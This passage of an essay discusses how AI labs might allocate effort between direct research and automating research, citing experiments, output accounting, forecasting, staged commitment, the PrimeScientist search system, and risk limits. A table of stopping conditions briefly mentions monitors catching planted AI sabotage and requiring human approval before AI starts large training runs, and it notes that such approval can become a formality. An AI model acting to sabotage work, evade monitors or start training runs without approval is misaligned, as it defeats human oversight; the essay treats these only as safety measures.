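METR (2026) found in its second trial that experiments that forbid people to use AI no longer work well. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded hours were unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. It is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

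A lab can avoid the problem by varying how much AI its teams get. For example, it could give half of them twice their usual agent budget for three months, so nobody has to work without agents. Comparing the two halves measures the return on additional agents, the quantity needed to apply the rule of equal marginal returns. METR's design instead measures the value of having any AI.

Labs can also allocate compute at random. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they invent with each. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour too, and suggest using AI in place of people to reduce the cost. A lab could start by setting aside a small reserve of chips and distributing it by lottery among experiments that narrowly miss approval.

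Varying both inputs shows whether they help each other. Suppose the ordinary teams average 100 points on some measure of useful results:

| | Usual compute | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual agents** | 100 | 110 |
| **Extra agents** | 108 | 125 |

Extra agents add 8 points with the usual compute and 15 with extra compute. A lab that tested extra agents only with its usual compute would undervalue them if it planned to buy more chips.

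Such experiments need many teams to detect a gain of a few percent. Teams also share code, so a tool that one team writes with its extra agents may help the comparison teams and make the benefit look smaller. A three-month trial can't measure much of the benefit of tools that take a year to become useful, so this method is better for testing the running of automation than the building of it. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a lab that can afford a training run at the largest scale can test whether an idea works at that scale.

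### Tracking output per dollar

A slower method, but one that doesn't disturb anyone, is to record the resources each type of work uses and what it produces. The lab first has to sort its work into types. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model R&D into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, though it has published only the totals. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to label the jobs on a computing cluster and the activities on researchers' screens.

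Deciding which team gets credit for a result is harder. Suppose the teams improving models directly spend $160 million and produce 110 useful results, while the automation team spends $40 million and produces 15. Direct work then yields 0.69 results per $1 million, and automation yields 0.38. But if 20 of the direct teams' results depended on the automation team's new tools, and the lab credits those results to automation instead, the figures become 0.56 and 0.88. Because the ranking depends on how the lab assigns credit, the lab could cut its most productive team by mistake.

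The total cost of work also includes mistakes that people find later. Chan and colleagues recommend randomly sampling AI-written code and analyses, and recording who reviewed them, what defects turned up and how long it took to find them. If defects take months to appear, a quarter's output per dollar will look better than it was.

Some common proxies for research output are ambiguous. The share of research spending that goes to compute should rise as agents take over work, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or a lab wastes them. The pace of progress may also change suddenly. Chan and colleagues note that AI could do nearly all of a lab's research tasks without speeding up progress much, because one remaining human task limits the pace. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically, but records would show only slightly more automation.

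### Forecasting

The lab in the example needs probabilities for the next two years, but records cover only the past. Extending past trends can produce poor forecasts, because trends in AI have changed abruptly before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the growth that followed.

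A break in a trend can be hard to measure even after it has happened. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's figures after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The writer had speculated about the pace of progress in an earlier piece and admits to having completely failed to anticipate the jump. The article also suggests that the jump may be temporary, because Mythos Preview was reportedly a larger kind of model than its predecessors.

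An honest forecaster could use either multiple, and the choice could easily move the chance of compounding from 5% to 15%, enough to reverse the hypothetical lab's decision. The lab should therefore try several starting points and check whether it still prefers the same budget under each one.

A lab should also record how accurate its forecasters are. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 15% chance, about three should happen. A lab makes too few large budget decisions to test anyone this way, but it can ask for forecasts on dozens of smaller matters, such as whether a new tool will cut debugging time by a fifth before March. People who do well on these may still be wrong about compounding, which is a much less familiar kind of event.

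### Committing in stages

Because all of these methods are weak, a lab may prefer to commit gradually. It could move 10% of its effort to automation for six months, then expand to 30% or stop.

Suppose the hypothetical lab loses 2 units of progress by running the trial, including the loss from starting the full programme later. If the trial is right 80% of the time, the lab averages 108.9 units, only 0.9 more than if it moved 30% at once. If the trial is right 95% of the time, the average rises to 112.4. Staging is worthwhile only if the trial is informative and sacrifices little progress.

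The example also gives a condition for stopping. If the worst result happens, the lab gets 85 units. If it does not, the average of the other two results is 131. Automation is therefore the better choice until the lab believes that the worst result has a probability of more than

$$\frac{131-100}{131-85} \approx 67\%$$

The lab started at 50%, so a mildly disappointing trial should not end the programme.

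A trial can be too short to tell a slow start from a failure. If tools whose benefits will eventually compound look just as poor after six months as tools that never work, a poor start could lead to an outcome of either 85 or 180. The probability-weighted average is about 107, so the lab should continue, as it should after a good start. Since the trial cannot change the decision, the lab would do better to skip it or find an earlier sign of compounding, such as whether the first tools are making the next ones quicker to build.

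It helps to write the conditions down before the results arrive, while nobody's job depends on them. They can cover safety as well as productivity. The measures of oversight in this table come from Chan and colleagues, while the thresholds are illustrative:

| What the lab measures | Expand if | Stop or shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output of teams with larger agent budgets | It exceeds the extra cost in two successive quarters | It falls short in two successive quarters |
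| Time to build each new tool | It keeps falling | It has not fallen after a year |
| Serious defects in AI-written work | They are no more common than in human work | They double |
| Planted sabotage that monitors catch in tests | At least 95% | Less than 80% |
| Large training runs that AI can start without approval | None | Any |

Chan and colleagues would worry most if AI's role in major decisions and the defects in its work grew at the same time. They also warn that most such measures lag, so the conditions for stopping should be strict enough to apply before the damage is obvious.

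Outside funders can also release part of a grant or investment only after the recipient meets a condition. This is harder when most of the money goes to a long-term chip contract, because the recipient must commit to the whole amount at the start.

### PrimeScientist

Researchers have begun to automate a small version of the allocation problem. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which research directions an AI agent should pursue as its budget runs down. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, by contrast, keeps working on its current best version.

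PrimeScientist stores research plans in a tree. One agent, the reflector, writes a first plan and later proposes up to three variations on any plan that the system has tested. A second agent, the executor, carries out a plan by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The attempt then receives a score between 0 and 1. Each branch has a value $Q$, the average score of the tested plans in it. The system drops any new plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent's value.

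At each fork, the system picks a tested branch with a probability proportional to

$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. An untested plan has no score yet, so its weight depends on the parent's value and the reflector's guess about how promising it is. Suppose two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.5. With the whole budget left, the system picks the better one 55% of the time. With half left, it does so 59% of the time, and with a tenth left, 86%. Early on, a result from a weaker branch can still guide many later attempts. Near the end, there is little time to use what it teaches.

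Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch on 24 tasks. Both systems used GPT-5 and had up to 1.5 million tokens per task, including planning.

| Tests | Average score, PrimeScientist | Average score, autoresearch | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks that rediscover known AI findings | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 and 27.0 |
| 8 tasks in code optimisation and puzzles | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 and 17.5 |
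| 4 machine learning competitions | Better on two | Better on two | 11–15 and 21–25 per task |

The evidence that PrimeScientist needs fewer attempts than autoresearch is more convincing than the evidence that it scores higher. It needed fewer attempts on 23 of the 24 tasks. Its whole lead in code optimisation came from one puzzle on which autoresearch scored zero, and without that puzzle the averages were 0.505 and 0.506. Most of these comparisons used a single search per task. When Yu and colleagues ran three searches on each of six optimisation tasks with a smaller model, the average scores were again almost identical, at 0.436, but PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

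Another test changed only the selection rule. On eight tasks, the budget-sensitive rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the best branch, 0.551 for a standard tree-search rule and 0.546 for random choice. Random choice did best on two of the tasks, so these differences may partly be luck.

A lab could probably use this method to manage its agents' work on a single problem, especially when each attempt uses many chips. Both systems had the same token limit, so the benefit was needing fewer experiments. However, Yu and colleagues did not match the systems on chip time, and a plan that takes fewer attempts could still use more chip time.

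PrimeScientist's method would be harder to apply to a whole lab's budget. It needs a score soon after every attempt, and it rates a plan by the plan's own score and those of its variations. A tool that improves nothing this month but speeds up fifty later projects would score near zero, and the system would drop it. The method would therefore be biased against building automation, the investment the lab is trying to evaluate. A lab also makes only a few large allocations a year, and it cannot move people between teams as easily as a program switches branches.

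Exploring widely at first and concentrating later may still apply here. This is consistent with the simple models of tool-building, in which a lab moves towards direct work as its deadline approaches. But many labs have no fixed deadline, because a successful lab raises more money. Such a lab should keep putting some effort into less promising directions for as long as it expects new funding that would let it use what it learns.

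### Risk as a cost and risk as a limit

So far the invented lab has counted only its own progress. Suppose that compounding gains would also harm people outside the lab, and that someone can express this harm in the same units. Automation is better by 8 units on average, and the harm occurs 15% of the time, so it cancels the advantage if it is at least

$$\frac{8}{0.15} \approx 53$$

With a harm of 40 units, automation is still better by 2. With a harm of 70, direct work is better by 2.5.

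Counting risk against the return in this way lets a lab compare every option on one scale, and it gives some weight to small risks. But the result depends on the size of the harm, which is usually the number people know least about, and the lab has an incentive to estimate it low. A large enough return can also outweigh any harm. If the best result were 250 units instead of 180, the harm would have to reach about 123 to change the decision.

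More information can even leave outsiders worse off. Suppose automation harms other people by 60 units if its gains compound. A lab that doesn't know whether they will compound should stay with direct work. If a pilot showed that they would, the lab would automate and the harm would occur, because 180 units minus the 60 of harm is 120, which is more than the 100 from direct work.

Alternatively, a lab can set a limit on risk that applies however large the potential return. Suppose it will accept at most a 1% chance of a severe accident. If moving 30% of its effort to automation carries a 3% chance and moving 10% carries a 1% chance, it may move only 10%. A limit makes sense when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to it. The lab also doesn't have to assign a value to a catastrophe.

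A 1% limit on risk is no less arbitrary than an estimate of harm. A strict limit could rule out work that would save many lives, and a lab that considers only the limit has no reason to reduce a risk from 0.9% to 0.1%. Direct capability work also carries risk, so a limit that applies only to automation may push a lab towards something just as dangerous.

A limit also has to apply to something measurable. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration by capping efficiency progress, so that doubling cumulative research effort never more than doubles efficiency. In the model this works however capable AI becomes, and at the central estimate it would mean lowering the return on research effort by only about 6%. But that return is so uncertain that a regulator would struggle to tell whether a lab was above the cap. A rule that no AI system may start a large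 training run without a person's approval is easier to check, although Chan and colleagues caution that the approval can become a formality.

The two treatments can be combined. A lab can first rule out every plan that breaks a limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. This also shows how much benefit the lab gives up by keeping the limit. If the benefit of automation is proportional to the effort, moving 10% of effort to automation instead of 30% reduces the average gain from 8 units to 2.7. Monitoring that would bring the risk of the larger programme down to 1% is then worth up to 5.3 units to the lab. The lab should set the limit before it runs any pilots, because learning that its gains will compound would give it a strong reason to raise the limit.
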